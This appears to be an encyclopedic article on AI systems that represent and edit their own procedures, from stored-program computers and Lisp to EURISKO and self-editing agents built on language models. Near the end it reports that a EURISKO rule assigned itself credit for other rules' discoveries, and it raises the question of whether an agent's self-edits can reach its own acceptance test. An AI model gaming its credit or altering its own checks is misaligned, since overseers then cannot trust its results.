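# AI systems that represent and modify their own procedures as data

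## How a program can be data

Some AI systems store their own procedures in a form they can read and rewrite. A procedure is a set of steps a system can carry out, such as sorting a list or booking a flight, as opposed to a fact it can state, such as the boiling point of water. Ordinary software carries out its steps without examining them, but a system that represents its procedures as data can look up how it does something, change one step and run the changed version.

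The idea of treating a program as data is about as old as the electronic computer. It has since appeared in programming languages that represent programs as nested lists, in experimental systems that keep knowledge and programs in a single large graph, and in agents built on language models, some of which now edit their own source code. Researchers care about it partly because a system that can modify its own program might improve itself, and perhaps get better at improving itself, and partly because people would then have to oversee a program that no longer matches the one they wrote.

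### Instructions and numbers in one memory

The operators of ENIAC, an electronic calculator of the 1940s, set its program with cables, plugs and switches, so they had to rewire it for each new problem. The designers of its successor, EDVAC, wanted it to keep its instructions in electronic memory. In *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945) observed that the instructions for a complicated problem take up a lot of space and that the machine has to store them, just as it stores intermediate results. He found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". Computers that follow this plan are called stored-program computers, and nearly every computer now in use is one.

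Storing instructions and data in one kind of memory was meant to make the machine simpler, because memory was the hardest part to build, as Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014) show in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*. It also meant that an instruction was a pattern of digits at a numbered location, which another instruction could change like any other pattern of digits. The EDVAC plan depended on this. It had no special instruction for ending a loop or stepping through a table, so a program had to do both by altering the addresses inside its own instructions.

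Von Neumann also limited how a program could change its own instructions. One of the 32 bits in each memory word marked the word as instruction or data, and when a program wrote to an instruction word, only the address in it changed. A program could make an "add" use a number from a different address but could not turn it into a "jump". The first plan for a stored-program machine therefore already had a small protected core, a part of the system that its own edits could not reach. Later designs, including one from von Neumann's own group, dropped the restriction, but programmers soon had less need to modify instructions because new hardware features handled loops and tables. According to Haigh and colleagues, self-modifying code has for decades been considered a serious breach of good practice, except in systems software such as the loaders that place programs in memory.

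In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, a British computer design, Alan Turing described how a program can construct an instruction and then obey it. His example was a loop that computes a reciprocal by repeatedly improving an estimate. On each round, the program computes a quantity that is 0 while the error is too large and 1 once it is small enough, then adds this quantity to the instruction at the loop's branch point. Adding 1 changes the instruction, and the loop ends. Turing then imagined a machine whose instructions had changed beyond recognition after long operation, but which still did useful work, perhaps far more efficiently than at the start. He said that the power to alter instructions gives a machine a mechanism for learning from experience, but that "this of course does not get us very far".

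### What an interpreter does

A procedure stored as digits in memory does nothing until an interpreter, which can be a program or a machine, carries it out. The encoding is the data structure that holds the procedure, such as text, a tree or a graph. A processor chip interprets machine instructions, and a Python interpreter interprets text written in Python. *Metaprogramming Lecture Notes* (Amin, 2018) describes a compiler as a program that translates another program into an equivalent one, whereas an interpreter turns a program's description into a running process.

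The Source Academy edition of the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs* compares an interpreter to a machine that takes in a description of another machine and then behaves like that machine. Given the definition of the factorial function, the interpreter computes factorials. An electrical circuit that could read the plans of any other circuit and act as that circuit would be almost unimaginably complex, but an interpreter is a fairly short program.

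Whether something is a program or data depends on the level at which it is viewed. To the person typing it, `(* x x)` is an instruction to square a number, while the interpreter receives a list of three symbols and applies rules to it. Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) add in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* that an item can switch between the two roles but cannot fill both at once unless the system copies it.

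### One procedure, taken apart and changed

Take the procedure "double a number, then add one". As text, in Python, it reads:

```
def f(x): return 2 * x + 1
```

In Lisp, a family of programming languages that began in the late 1950s, it is a nested list. The operation comes first in each pair of brackets, and the word `lambda` announces a function whose input has the name `x`:

```
(lambda (x) (+ (* 2 x) 1))
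```

As a syntax tree, with each operation above the things it operates on, it looks like this:

```
   lambda x
      |
      +
     / \
    *   1
   / \
  2   x
```

The list and the tree have the same structure, since each pair of brackets in the list corresponds to a branching point in the tree. The Python text leaves that structure implicit. Only a convention puts the multiplication before the addition, and a program called a parser has to work out the tree from the characters before the code can run.

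John McCarthy (1960) introduced the list notation in *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*. He wanted it for the Advice Taker, a proposed program that would handle both statements and commands and carry out the commands with some common sense. Every expression in his system is either an indivisible symbol or a pair of smaller expressions. One basic operation returns the first half of a pair, another returns the second half, and a third joins two expressions into a new pair. With these three operations, a program can reach any part of any expression and build any other expression.

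Normally a Lisp interpreter runs whatever it receives. Given the procedure followed by the number 5, it returns 11. Quoting switches this off:

```
(setq p (quote (lambda (x) (+ (* 2 x) 1))))
```

Now `p` is the name of a list with three items (the symbol `lambda`, the list of inputs and the body), and the interpreter has computed nothing. A program can change the list with `subst`, which McCarthy defined in the same paper. It walks down the tree and builds a new one in which one symbol replaces another:

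```
(subst 3 2 p)   gives   (lambda (x) (+ (* 3 x) 1))
```

`subst` leaves the original list unchanged, which is useful if the change turns out badly. But it replaces every match. In "double a number, then add two", it would change both the 2 used for doubling and the 2 being added. To change only one of them, a program has to find the node by its position in the tree.

Evaluation turns the list back into action:

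```
(eval (list (subst 3 2 p) 5))   gives   16
```

Here `list` combines the edited procedure and the number 5 into one expression, and `eval` is the interpreter itself, available as an ordinary function. The interpreter pairs `x` with 5, looks up `x` when it reaches the multiplication, computes 15, and adds 1. A system that changes its own procedures does some version of this. It gets the encoding, edits it, and passes the result to an interpreter. Text-based languages allow this too. JavaScript's `eval`, for instance, parses a string and runs the result. Reflection is a stronger ability, in which a running program inspects and changes its own code or state and the changes affect what it does next. It requires more from the interpreter than this example does.

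### Functions, variables and types

A function is a rule that gives a definite output for each input. McCarthy pointed out that an expression such as y² + x is not yet a function, because someone applying it to 3 and 4 cannot tell which number belongs to which letter. The answer could be 13 or 19. Writing `lambda (x y)` in front of the expression makes x 3 and y 4, so the answer is 19.

The letters are variables, names that stand for inputs. Renaming `x` to `n` throughout the example changes the text but not the procedure. Careless renaming can cause errors. Ben Lynn writes in *Lambda Calculus*, a tutorial on the mathematical notation behind `lambda`, that an early version of his interpreter confused two different variables with the same name and returned a wrong result. Some encodings use no variables and build everything from combinators, functions that are combined only by applying one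 to another.

A type describes what kind of thing an expression is. The example takes a number and returns a number. If an edit replaces the 1 with the word "hello", the result is still a well-formed tree, but a type checker can reject it before it runs because addition needs two numbers. The checker would accept the change from 2 to 3, whether or not that change is correct. Stricter type systems rule out more programs, and Lynn notes that some guarantee that every program eventually stops. A language with that guarantee cannot express every possible computation.

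### Seeing the outputs and seeing the structure

Compare the example with a second procedure:

```
(lambda (x) (+ x (+ x 1)))
```

Suppose one program multiplies a number by two and adds one, while a second adds the number to itself and then adds one. Both give the same answer for every number, so someone with extensional access, who can only supply inputs and observe outputs, cannot tell them apart. Someone with intensional access can also see the programs' internal structure, including that only the first contains a multiplication and so has a doubling step to edit.

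Another weakness of extensional access is that a thousand correct outputs don't guarantee that the next one will be correct. With intensional access, we can sometimes check all inputs at once. For example, a little algebra proves that these two procedures give the same output for every input.

In mathematics, one can always replace an expression with an equal one, but this rule fails once a program can inspect the structure of expressions. Lynn demonstrates this with the function that returns its input unchanged. Applying it to `x` gives `x`, so the two expressions are equal, but their quoted forms differ because one tree contains an extra step. Simplifying one procedure may therefore change the behaviour of another that examines it.

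McCarthy observed that when the same sub-expression occurs twice, the machine may store it once or twice, a difference that even the full tree does not show. The program's results are the same either way, but the time and memory it needs differ.

### Weights and scaffold

An agent built on a language model keeps its procedures in two places: the model's weights and the scaffold around the model. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory that turn the model into an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on agents that change both, includes in the scaffold the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the code that calls tools, the rules for retrying after a failure and the code that extracts an answer. Lilian Weng's *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026)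 adds files that serve as lasting memory.

Both are data in the sense that a program can read and overwrite them, as training does with weights. But a model that can double a number and add one has no node marked "double" that an editor could swap for "triple". The skill is usually spread over many numbers that also serve other purposes. Thórisson and colleagues likewise do not count adjusting parameters as self-programming, because it does not assemble a program from actions.

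The scaffold is ordinary text and code, and the agent can open it like any other file. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a system that optimises scaffolds automatically, raised a coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7 to 77.0 without changing the model. According to *SIA*, most such edits tidy up parsing, retries and tool calls, and they rarely add reasoning about the subject of the task.

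The scaffold also has two interpreters. Python or a similar language runs the code, and the language model carries out the prompts, which are procedures in English. Turing described his machine as interpreting its instructions in a quite definite manner, but a language model may act differently on the same prompt from one run to the next. An edit to a prompt therefore has a less certain effect than the change from 2 to 3 in the Lisp list.

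### Recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system's changes to itself make it better at producing further improvements. An agent that rewrites its retry rules and then completes more tasks has improved itself, but the process is recursive only if the agent also gets better at rewriting.

The argument behind the term "recursive self-improvement" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected people to put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the argument its best-known form: designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* starts from Good's statement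 of the argument, did much to spread the term. Recursive self-improvement was a main subject of his debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, which Dai and Crowley summarise in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Good's argument depends on a machine's skill at design and does not mention editable procedures. Whether editable procedures would have the same result is a separate question.

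### The decisions in order

A designer must first decide whether the system may only store its procedures and fetch them whole, or may also edit their parts. Thórisson and colleagues describe three levels of editing. A system may compose new programs from a fixed stock of basic actions, add new basic actions to the stock, or change the principles by which it does these things. Each deeper level makes the system more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse. They warn that without good principles to guide it, a system that programs itself is worse off than an ordinary one, because more can go wrong.

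The designer next chooses an encoding, which affects how likely a small edit is to have a small and predictable effect. Trees of combinators are one elaborate encoding, and typed atom graphs, whose nodes and links hold both knowledge and procedures, are another. The designer must then give the running system a way to reach its own code, and choose an acceptance rule, the test or proof that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. Finally, the designer must protect some part of the system from modification. The 1945 plan for EDVAC used one bit per word for this. If an agent can open its own source files, the designer must decide whether the protected part includes the acceptance rule.

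## Storing and retrieving procedures versus editing their parts

A designer must first decide what the system may do with its procedures. Many agents built on language models store procedures in their memory of earlier work, such as instructions for filing an expense claim or a script that cleans a spreadsheet. Finding and following a stored procedure is much easier than changing one of its steps and predicting the effect. The designer's options fall into six levels.

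| Level | What the system can do | What the encoding must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Recall | Find a stored fact or note | Text that the system can search |
| 2. Run | Find a whole procedure and carry it out | A name or description to search by, and a form the interpreter accepts |
| 3. Read | Say what each step does and which other steps depend on it | Separate steps, with the links between them |
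| 4. Edit | Change one step and predict the effect, at least roughly | A way to write to one step and leave the rest alone |
| 5. Combine | Build a new procedure from parts of old ones | Steps with known inputs and outputs, which fit inside other procedures |
| 6. Edit the editor | Change the procedure that makes the changes | The same editable form for that procedure too |

In these terms, the self-programming that Thórisson and colleagues describe starts at combining, and its deepest level is editing the editor.

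### One routine at six levels

Suppose an office agent has a routine for writing a weekly sales report:

1. Load the week's sales records.
2. Add up the sales.
3. Divide the total by the number of records to get the average sale.
4. Write a paragraph that gives the total and the average.
5. Email the paragraph to the manager.

In a week with no sales, step 3 divides by zero and the routine stops before sending anything.

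If the agent can only recall notes, it may find one from an earlier holiday week that reads "report failed, no sales". The note gives the cause of the failure but no steps to carry out. If the agent can run stored procedures, it finds and starts the routine, which fails at the same point. The routine could be a compiled program that nobody can read, since the agent only needs to start it.

An agent that can read the steps traces the failure to the division. It can also work out that without step 3 the total would still be right, but step 4 would have no average to put in the paragraph.

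To edit the routine, the agent changes step 3 to "if there are no records, set the average to 'none'; otherwise divide". It predicts that the report will now go out in empty weeks and stay the same in all others, and it checks this by running the routine on one empty week and one week with records. The prediction can still miss an effect on step 4, which expects a number and may now write that the average sale was "£none". An agent that knows which steps use the average will check them before it saves the edit.

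An agent that can combine parts takes the check for missing records and puts it before a division in the stock report. *SkillRevise* (2026), a system that revises written procedures for agents, starts with a small collection of general repairs like this. One adds a check for missing or malformed data, and comes with a description of the faults that call for it and a warning not to check for one task's expected values. Small parts are easier to reuse this way. Thórisson and colleagues argue that large building blocks hide much of their internal structure, making it harder for a system to inspect itself.

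At the last level, the agent edits its own repair procedure. Suppose that after each failure it edits the routine and re-runs only the case that failed. It could add a step to the repair procedure that tests every new or edited routine on empty input before saving it. Later repairs would then catch similar faults in routines unrelated to sales. If a human engineer adds that step instead, the agent is still only editing its routines, however good its repairs become.

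### Tests for telling the levels apart

An agent's description of its own abilities is weak evidence, so an assessor needs tasks that an agent at a lower level will fail. For example, the assessor can test whether an agent can run a procedure for writing a report, rather than only recall it, by asking for the report instead of directions for writing it.

To test reading, the assessor asks the system what would change without step 3. *FABLE* (2025), a benchmark on procedural text, includes questions like this. In one, the system is given a plan for moving disks between pegs and must say whether skipping the first move would make the second invalid. A yes-or-no answer may be a lucky guess, so the assessor should then delete the step, run the procedure and compare the result with the prediction. The input should be one that the deleted step affects. Deleting the check for missing records, for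 example, changes nothing in a week when no records are missing.

Running the shortened version also guards against the assessor seeing links between steps that do not exist in the system. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) measured the real links in language models' written reasoning by removing one sentence, having the model regenerate a later sentence with random variation switched off, and checking whether its meaning changed.

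To test editing, the assessor asks the agent to repair one step, then compares the old and new versions to check that everything outside that step is identical. *CausalFlow* (2026) applies a similar idea to the record of a failed run. It replaces one step, reruns the later steps and looks for the smallest replacement that turns failure into success. This fixes only that run, so for a lasting repair the agent has to write the change back into the stored procedure.

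The assessor must also check that the edit alters what the agent does next, because an edit can easily have no effect. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Recuris, a system that edits an agent's memory. One edit broke the link to the memory, so the agent did not call on it in any of the 86 test tasks. The edited version scored about the same as the original, which could be mistaken for a sign that the new content was useless.

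Success after an edit can also mislead, because the system may have succeeded simply by trying again. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes lasting changes to a system's state from gains that come from using more computation on a task. Yu and colleagues measured the two separately on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Allowing four attempts instead of one, with the memory unchanged, raised the success rate by 26.4 percentage points. Editing the memory between attempts added only 2.3 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Testing an edit therefore requires comparing the edited system with an unedited one that gets the same number of attempts.

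An assessor can test whether an agent can combine procedures by giving it a task whose steps exist only in separate procedures. To test whether the agent can edit its editor, the assessor can give it the same failures before and after it changes its repair procedure. If it repairs them the same way both times, the change has not affected the editor.

### Documents, skills, prompts and weights

An agent that searches a company's manuals can often explain the steps of a procedure and predict what would happen if one were left out, provided it uses a capable model. But if it cannot edit the manual, it will encounter any fault in the procedure again next time. It may find a workaround, but the workaround is lost when the conversation ends.

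Skill libraries store procedures in a form that agents can usually change. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a reusable package of files for one class of tasks, with written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or examples. The files have no effect until a scaffold finds them and gives the model the instructions. Formats vary among the systems compared in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026). Memp stores both step-by-step instructions and higher-level scripts, while Hermes uses structured plans that its agents criticise, merge and edit.

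Editable files can still go unmaintained. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey, warns that an agent may save a shortcut that worked on one benchmark as if it were a general skill. It recommends checking skills, keeping old versions, retiring skills that no longer work and undoing bad changes. According to another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), almost no system rechecks a stored procedure when reusing it. In the sales example, a library without this check would return the faulty routine every week.

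Prompts and written skills are readable, but their steps often have no clear boundaries. One sentence may contain an action, a condition and an exception. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Synapse*, worked with a skill for answering questions about scanned documents, with instructions to return only the requested value and usually to leave out units. When asked for a turnover that the document gave as "41,809.82 crores", the agent answered "41,809.82", omitting a factor of ten million.

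Synapse handles such faults with a program that contains no language model. The program picks out the actions and conditions it recognises in the skill and links each one to its exact words. A language model then proposes a change to one instruction, and the program replaces only that instruction's words, so the other instructions stay identical whatever the model proposes. After a repair based on similar failures, the agent gave the turnover correctly, with the word "crores".

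Predicting an edit's effect is harder than confining the edit. Because the model's answers vary, Synapse predicts only which test questions an edit might affect, then runs them. After this repair, the agent began adding a comma to an amount written in words on a receipt, which made a correct answer wrong. The agent had not reported using the edited instruction on that question, but Synapse caught the error because the question involved a neighbouring instruction. Synapse still kept the edit because the new skill passed more questions in a separate set.

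Across two benchmarks and three models, Synapse beat the best competing method by 1.6 to 4.5 points. Replacing its structured repair and choice of tests with simpler text editing lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.2 points. These losses are modest compared with the total improvement over the original skills, which was up to 14.7 points, so plain text editing can also improve skills considerably.

Other systems confine edits more loosely. *SkillProx* (2026) instructs the model in its prompt to edit a skill in place and "never redraft it wholesale", but the model may not comply. In *Program-Aided Patchable Skill Evolution* (2026), the model lists the lines to insert or delete. An assessor can easily see what changed, but line numbers do not show which other lines depend on the change.

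Weights do not fit neatly into the six levels, because a system can alter a procedure in its weights without being able to read it. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could teach a model to write a sensible report in an empty week. The model's behaviour would change, so the training would pass the test of whether an edit has any effect. But the weights have no separate steps, so no one could compare the old and new versions and confirm that only the handling of empty weeks had changed.

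*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) points out that agents following written workflows sometimes leave out steps. It proposes guiding the agent by adjusting the model's internal activity instead of giving it text to follow. This may help the agent act on what it has learned, but the steps are no longer readable.

Researchers can recover some of the structure inside a model. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied how models keep track of objects in boxes. When an object is taken out of a box, CodeLlama-13B attaches a "removed" mark to the object, not to the box. This suggested that the model would make mistakes when the object was put back, and it did. The researchers had found a faulty step and predicted its effect, but only for one small operation and with special tools. The model could not inspect its own workings in this way.

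### Whether retrieval is enough

For many practical tasks, an agent may need only good search and a strong model. Such a model can read the faulty sales routine, notice that the week has no records, and still write a sensible report.

*MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) compared memory systems that prepare a store in advance with coding agents that search the raw text when a question arrives, using 152 questions about one long conversation. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak model, Mem0, a memory system that stores extracted facts, scored 78%, while the best searching agent, Pi, scored 63%. With Claude Opus 5.5, Pi scored 99% and Mem0 95%. Most of that gap came from photo captions that only the searching agents could read, so the two were about equally accurate. But building Mem0's memory alone cost $25.88, while Pi's whole run cost $6.95.

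Preparing a memory can also permanently lose information. In Peng's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87% with a store it had written itself using another system, Zep, but only 45% with one written by GPT-4o-mini. Peng used a single conversation and ran each test once. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across four benchmarks. Plain search over the raw history ranked first among memory systems in six of seven settings.

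These tests were mostly about recalling what people had said, and procedures are harder to find and reuse. In coding tasks, *REM* (2026) found that agents searching their raw records chose the related earlier run only 22.2% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best existing memory system. The records are so long that the few details identifying a problem get lost. Even when a usable earlier run was available, as it was for 94.8% of tasks in *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), raw records became less helpful the more the new task differed from the old one. Guidance adapted to the new task kept more of its value. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) suggests that records of experience are of limited use for new combinations of goals because they capture what worked before, but not how to break a task into parts.

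Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, tested retrieval and rewriting together, using a collection of about 34,000 public skills. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 35.4% of tasks without skills and 55.4% when the researchers made it load skills that experts had written for those tasks. When it had to find the expert skills in the collection, it solved 40.1%. It solved 48.2% when it first attempted the task and then rewrote and merged the skills it had found. In a separate set of tasks, it completed a programming problem by combining methods from two skills, neither of which was sufficient alone.

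Retrieval supplied the material, but the improvement came from changing and combining it, which search alone cannot do. Unless the agent saves the rewritten skill, it must repeat the same work next time.

Rewriting skills does not always help. When Liu and colleagues removed the expert skills from the collection, Claude solved 38.4% of tasks with the skills it found and 37.9% after rewriting them. For another model, Kimi K2.5, rewriting reduced the share of tasks solved from 33.5% to 26.7%, even with the expert skills available. To benefit from rewriting, agents need relevant skills to start from and enough judgement to tell which parts are useful.

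Results for skills that agents write from scratch are mixed. In *SkillsBench*, skills selected by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, whereas agents that wrote their own did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than with no skills. Some never found the skills they had written, and others followed instructions that were confidently stated but wrong. In *SkillAxe* (2026), however, libraries written by a language model raised success on spreadsheet tasks from 16% to 52%. The results may differ because those libraries came from a set of training tasks, while the *SkillsBench* agents wrote skills just before the task they had to solve. *SkillAxe* also found that a library of 22 skills, some of them improved versions of earlier ones, did as well as a library of 69 built only by adding skills.

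### Editing the memory but not the editor

Recuris, the system from Yu and colleagues, lets an AI edit an agent's memory. The memory has four parts: saved skills, a format for tracking which goals are still open, rules for when to show the model a skill, and checks for whether a goal is complete. After a failure, a separate "Meta-Agent" reads a structured record of the run, decides which parts were at fault and edits only those. A test accepts the edit if it fixes the failed task without hurting performance on other tasks too much. The language model, the Meta-Agent and the test never change.

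Finding the faulty part is difficult. Yu and colleagues planted faults in three of the parts and asked a judge model to locate them. The judge was right 13.0% of the time when it saw only the outcome, 37.0% with the ordinary transcript and 64.8% with the structured record. Always naming the same part would have scored 33.3%. To make a good repair, the system therefore needs a record of how each part behaved as well as a readable procedure.

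In simulated customer service for a shop, where the agent processes returns and exchanges, Recuris raised Claude Opus 5's score from 72.4% to 87.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58.3% to 76.1%. Both used a memory built from a third model's failures. On that third model, adding the saved skills alone gained 2.0 points, which could be chance, while tracking open goals alone gained 23.9. With the same skill library, the agent solved 83.6% of tasks when Recuris supplied the matching skill just before each change to the shop's database, and 65.6% when the skills were always in view.

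Eight accepted updates added 51 skills to the library, revised two and removed none. When Yu and colleagues removed groups of skills from one version, the results hardly changed. Recuris shows that confined edits to a memory can help a great deal, but it provides little evidence that the gains came from repairing individual skills.

Yu and colleagues call the process recursive in a bounded sense, because each edit affects later runs, and those runs supply the evidence for later edits. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, propose four criteria for what they call recursive self-design:

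- The target system is open to inspection and modification.
- An AI-driven process proposes the changes.
- Results on an external task influence which changes survive.
- The surviving versions can be the starting point for further rounds.

The criteria don't require a system to rewrite its weights, but they exclude ordinary tuning within a fixed set of options. A different retry count would be weak evidence of self-design, while a new editing tool would be stronger evidence because it changes how the system approaches its tasks.

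Recuris appears to meet all four criteria even though its Meta-Agent never changes, so the criteria are less strict than the sixth level. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* rates the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, as fully meeting all four. Because the agent edits itself, an improved version can make the next edit, but the outer loop that decides which versions to continue from stays fixed. An assessor who uses the criteria should also ask what will make the next edit and whether any earlier edit could have changed that editor.

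## Choosing an encoding in which small edits have predictable effects

A system gains little from being allowed to edit its own procedures if most edits break them. In the Lisp procedure for doubling a number and adding one, changing the 2 to a 3 turned doubling into tripling. Swapping the `*` and the `x` is just as small an edit, but it produces `(x 2 *)`, which fails because it uses a number as an operation. How often a small edit does something sensible depends on the encoding and on what the procedures are about.

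In *EURISKO*, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat (1983) used the predictability of small edits to explain why his program AM had worked well and why its successor, EURISKO, took six years to get going.

### Short definitions in AM

AM appeared in 1976 and searched for new mathematical concepts, starting from elementary set theory. It had 243 heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested what to try next. Each concept came with a Lisp function that tested whether something was an example of it. For a set whose members are all sets, the test looked roughly like this:

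```
(lambda (s) (and (set? s) (every s set?)))
```

To make the concept more general, AM could replace "set" with "list":

```
(lambda (s) (and (list? s) (every s list?)))
```

The result tests for lists of lists, which is a good concept. AM treated any function it produced this way as defining a concept, and might later look for examples of the concept and conjectures about it. Its other edits included joining two functions, removing an input and removing a recursion.

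AM had no deep grasp of mathematics to guide these edits. Lenat concluded that AM had been searching among short Lisp programs, many of which define useful mathematics because Lisp grew out of mathematics. In that light, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke". As AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits produced fewer useful results.

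Kenneth Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, called this match between the form of an expression and its meaning "tightness". Haase had rebuilt AM at MIT, though his first version reproduced only about half of its reported performance. He noted that multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting definitions and the operation that lists a number's divisors was five edits away. Trying every possible edit would eventually have found both, which made the discoveries less impressive. In his view, AM's real achievement was to define concepts such as number and prime along the way, which guided its later search.

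### Spreading a rule over many slots

Lenat then tried to discover new heuristics by the same method. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, both written in Lisp and sometimes more than a page long. Edits that had worked on mathematical definitions now "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". Lisp has no special connection with heuristics, and a blind change to a page of code usually breaks it.

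EURISKO stored each heuristic as a unit, a record with named slots, and over the years Lenat divided the IF and THEN parts among dozens of slots. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so Lenat created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands into it. The commands became shorter because the slot's definition supplied the details they had in common. After he did this for many kinds of test and action, the same kinds of edits as before began to produce a high share of useful heuristics.

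| What the program edited | Typical size of one piece of Lisp | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| AM's early concepts | A couple of lines | Often a meaningful concept |
| AM's later concepts | Half a page | Fewer useful concepts |
| Heuristics in two parts | 60 lines | Useless rules |
| Heuristics spread over slots | 3 lines | Many useful rules |

Slots also help because they label their contents. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts holds only commands that create new units, usually by copying an existing unit and changing it, and these commands should take about ten seconds per new unit. An editor that knows this can choose changes that fit the slot, and can tell that something is wrong if the edited version runs for ten minutes. Each kind of slot has its own unit, which records what the slot can contain, much as a type does.

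A well-labelled edit can still be bad. Heuristics in EURISKO had a quick test for whether they might be relevant, followed by a fuller test. In one heuristic, EURISKO replaced the AND in the quick test with OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but the fuller test no more often, so it only wasted time. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. The rules it kept included one against replacing AND with OR in an IF slot.

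Lenat and Brown also emphasise representation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, but the evidence for slots is the history of one project, not a controlled comparison. The heuristics changed along with the slots over those six years. When EURISKO designed fleets for a naval war game, Lenat reviewed the results about every twelve hours and removed heuristics he thought invalid. He also called part of his explanation "admittedly circular" because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain. In one long run on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot.

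An encoding that starts out well matched to its subject can also get worse as the system adds to it. Haase's example is how AM arrived at numbers. One heuristic, CANONIZE, looked for a way to make all lists of the same size identical, and did so by replacing every item with the symbol T. The lists (a b c) and (d e f) both became (T T T), which AM could then use as the number three. But CANONIZE worked only by spotting simple changes to lists, such as reordering or replacing their items, and it could find none in lists of identical Ts. AM used CANONIZE only once. A second Haase paper, also called *Discovery Systems* (1987), makes it a general requirement that a program be able to use the concepts it forms to form more. EURISKO partly met this requirement by adding slots, on average one new kind for every seven heuristics it found.

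### EURISKO's edits to its own code

EURISKO had units for 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of Lisp it ran on, and for about half of its own functions. Lenat had meant to cover all of them. The units let EURISKO gather data about its own code and change that code.

EURISKO's best-known attempt involved two Lisp comparison functions. `EQ` checks whether two values are the same object in memory, while `EQUAL` checks whether they have the same contents. Two separate copies of the list (a b) are `EQUAL` but not `EQ`. EURISKO collected examples of both and correctly conjectured that `EQ` was the stricter test. It then tried adding an `EQ` check at the start of `EQUAL`, so that the full comparison would run only when the quick one failed. `EQUAL` still gave the same results but, to Lenat's surprise, ran faster, because a fault in Interlisp had made it slow when its two inputs were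 the same object.

Next, EURISKO went through its own code and swapped `EQ` and `EQUAL`. Replacing `EQ` with `EQUAL` was mostly useless. Replacing `EQUAL` with `EQ` mostly caused bugs, although a few of the swaps improved the program. Each swap changes one word, and the program may run correctly until it compares two copies of the same list, so a small test can easily miss the fault.

EURISKO also tried making conditions more general by removing parts of them. If a condition checks that a list is not empty AND that its first item is a number, removing the first check causes an error when the list is empty. After several such errors, EURISKO wrote a rule that distinguished uses of AND that mean "do these in order" from uses where the parts are independent. Removing a part is likely to be safe only when the parts are independent.

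Lenat concluded that large programs are carefully engineered, so a random change to one is far more likely to cause an error than an improvement. EURISKO succeeded at programming only when it modified functions stored as units, in which each piece of code was short and had a known purpose.

Even that did not make it safe to edit EURISKO's control code, the loops that chose a task, carried it out and reviewed the result. Lenat had stored these as units too, so that EURISKO could improve them, but wrote that "this has always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor grasp of programming and of models of learning. Reading the control code was more useful than editing it, because it let EURISKO explain to a user what it was doing and detect when a rule's quick test took longer than its full one or when it might be stuck in a loop. Access to its own code also caused another problem. One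 rule came to assign itself credit for other rules' discoveries, and Lenat had to put some code out of EURISKO's reach.

### Syntactic and semantic distance

Looks and Goertzel (2009), in *Program Representation for General Intelligence*, tried to say in general terms what makes an encoding suitable for a system that learns programs. With unlimited computing power the choice would hardly matter, because the system could try every program. With limited power, they see four difficulties:

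- **Open-endedness.** Programs vary in size and shape, with no obvious upper limit. Many learning methods expect a fixed number of settings to adjust.
- **Over-representation.** Many different programs do the same thing, so a search may test the same behaviour again and again.
- **Chaotic execution.** Two programs that look almost the same may behave very differently.
- **High resource variance.** Some programs need far more time or memory than others.

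Chaotic execution is the problem that ruined most of EURISKO's swaps. Looks and Goertzel describe it precisely using two distances. Syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's tree into another's. Semantic distance is how much the programs differ in what they do, including the time and memory they use. To measure semantic distance, they treat each program's behaviour as a point in a space, with one dimension for the output on each input of interest and others for time and memory. The designer gives more weight to the dimensions that matter most.

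The procedures `2 * x + 1` and `x + (x + 1)` are several edits apart but always give the same output, so their behavior differs only in the time and memory they use. Changing `2 * x + 1` to `3 * x + 1` takes one edit and changes the output by `x`. In a good encoding, programs that are a few edits apart usually behave similarly, and vice versa.

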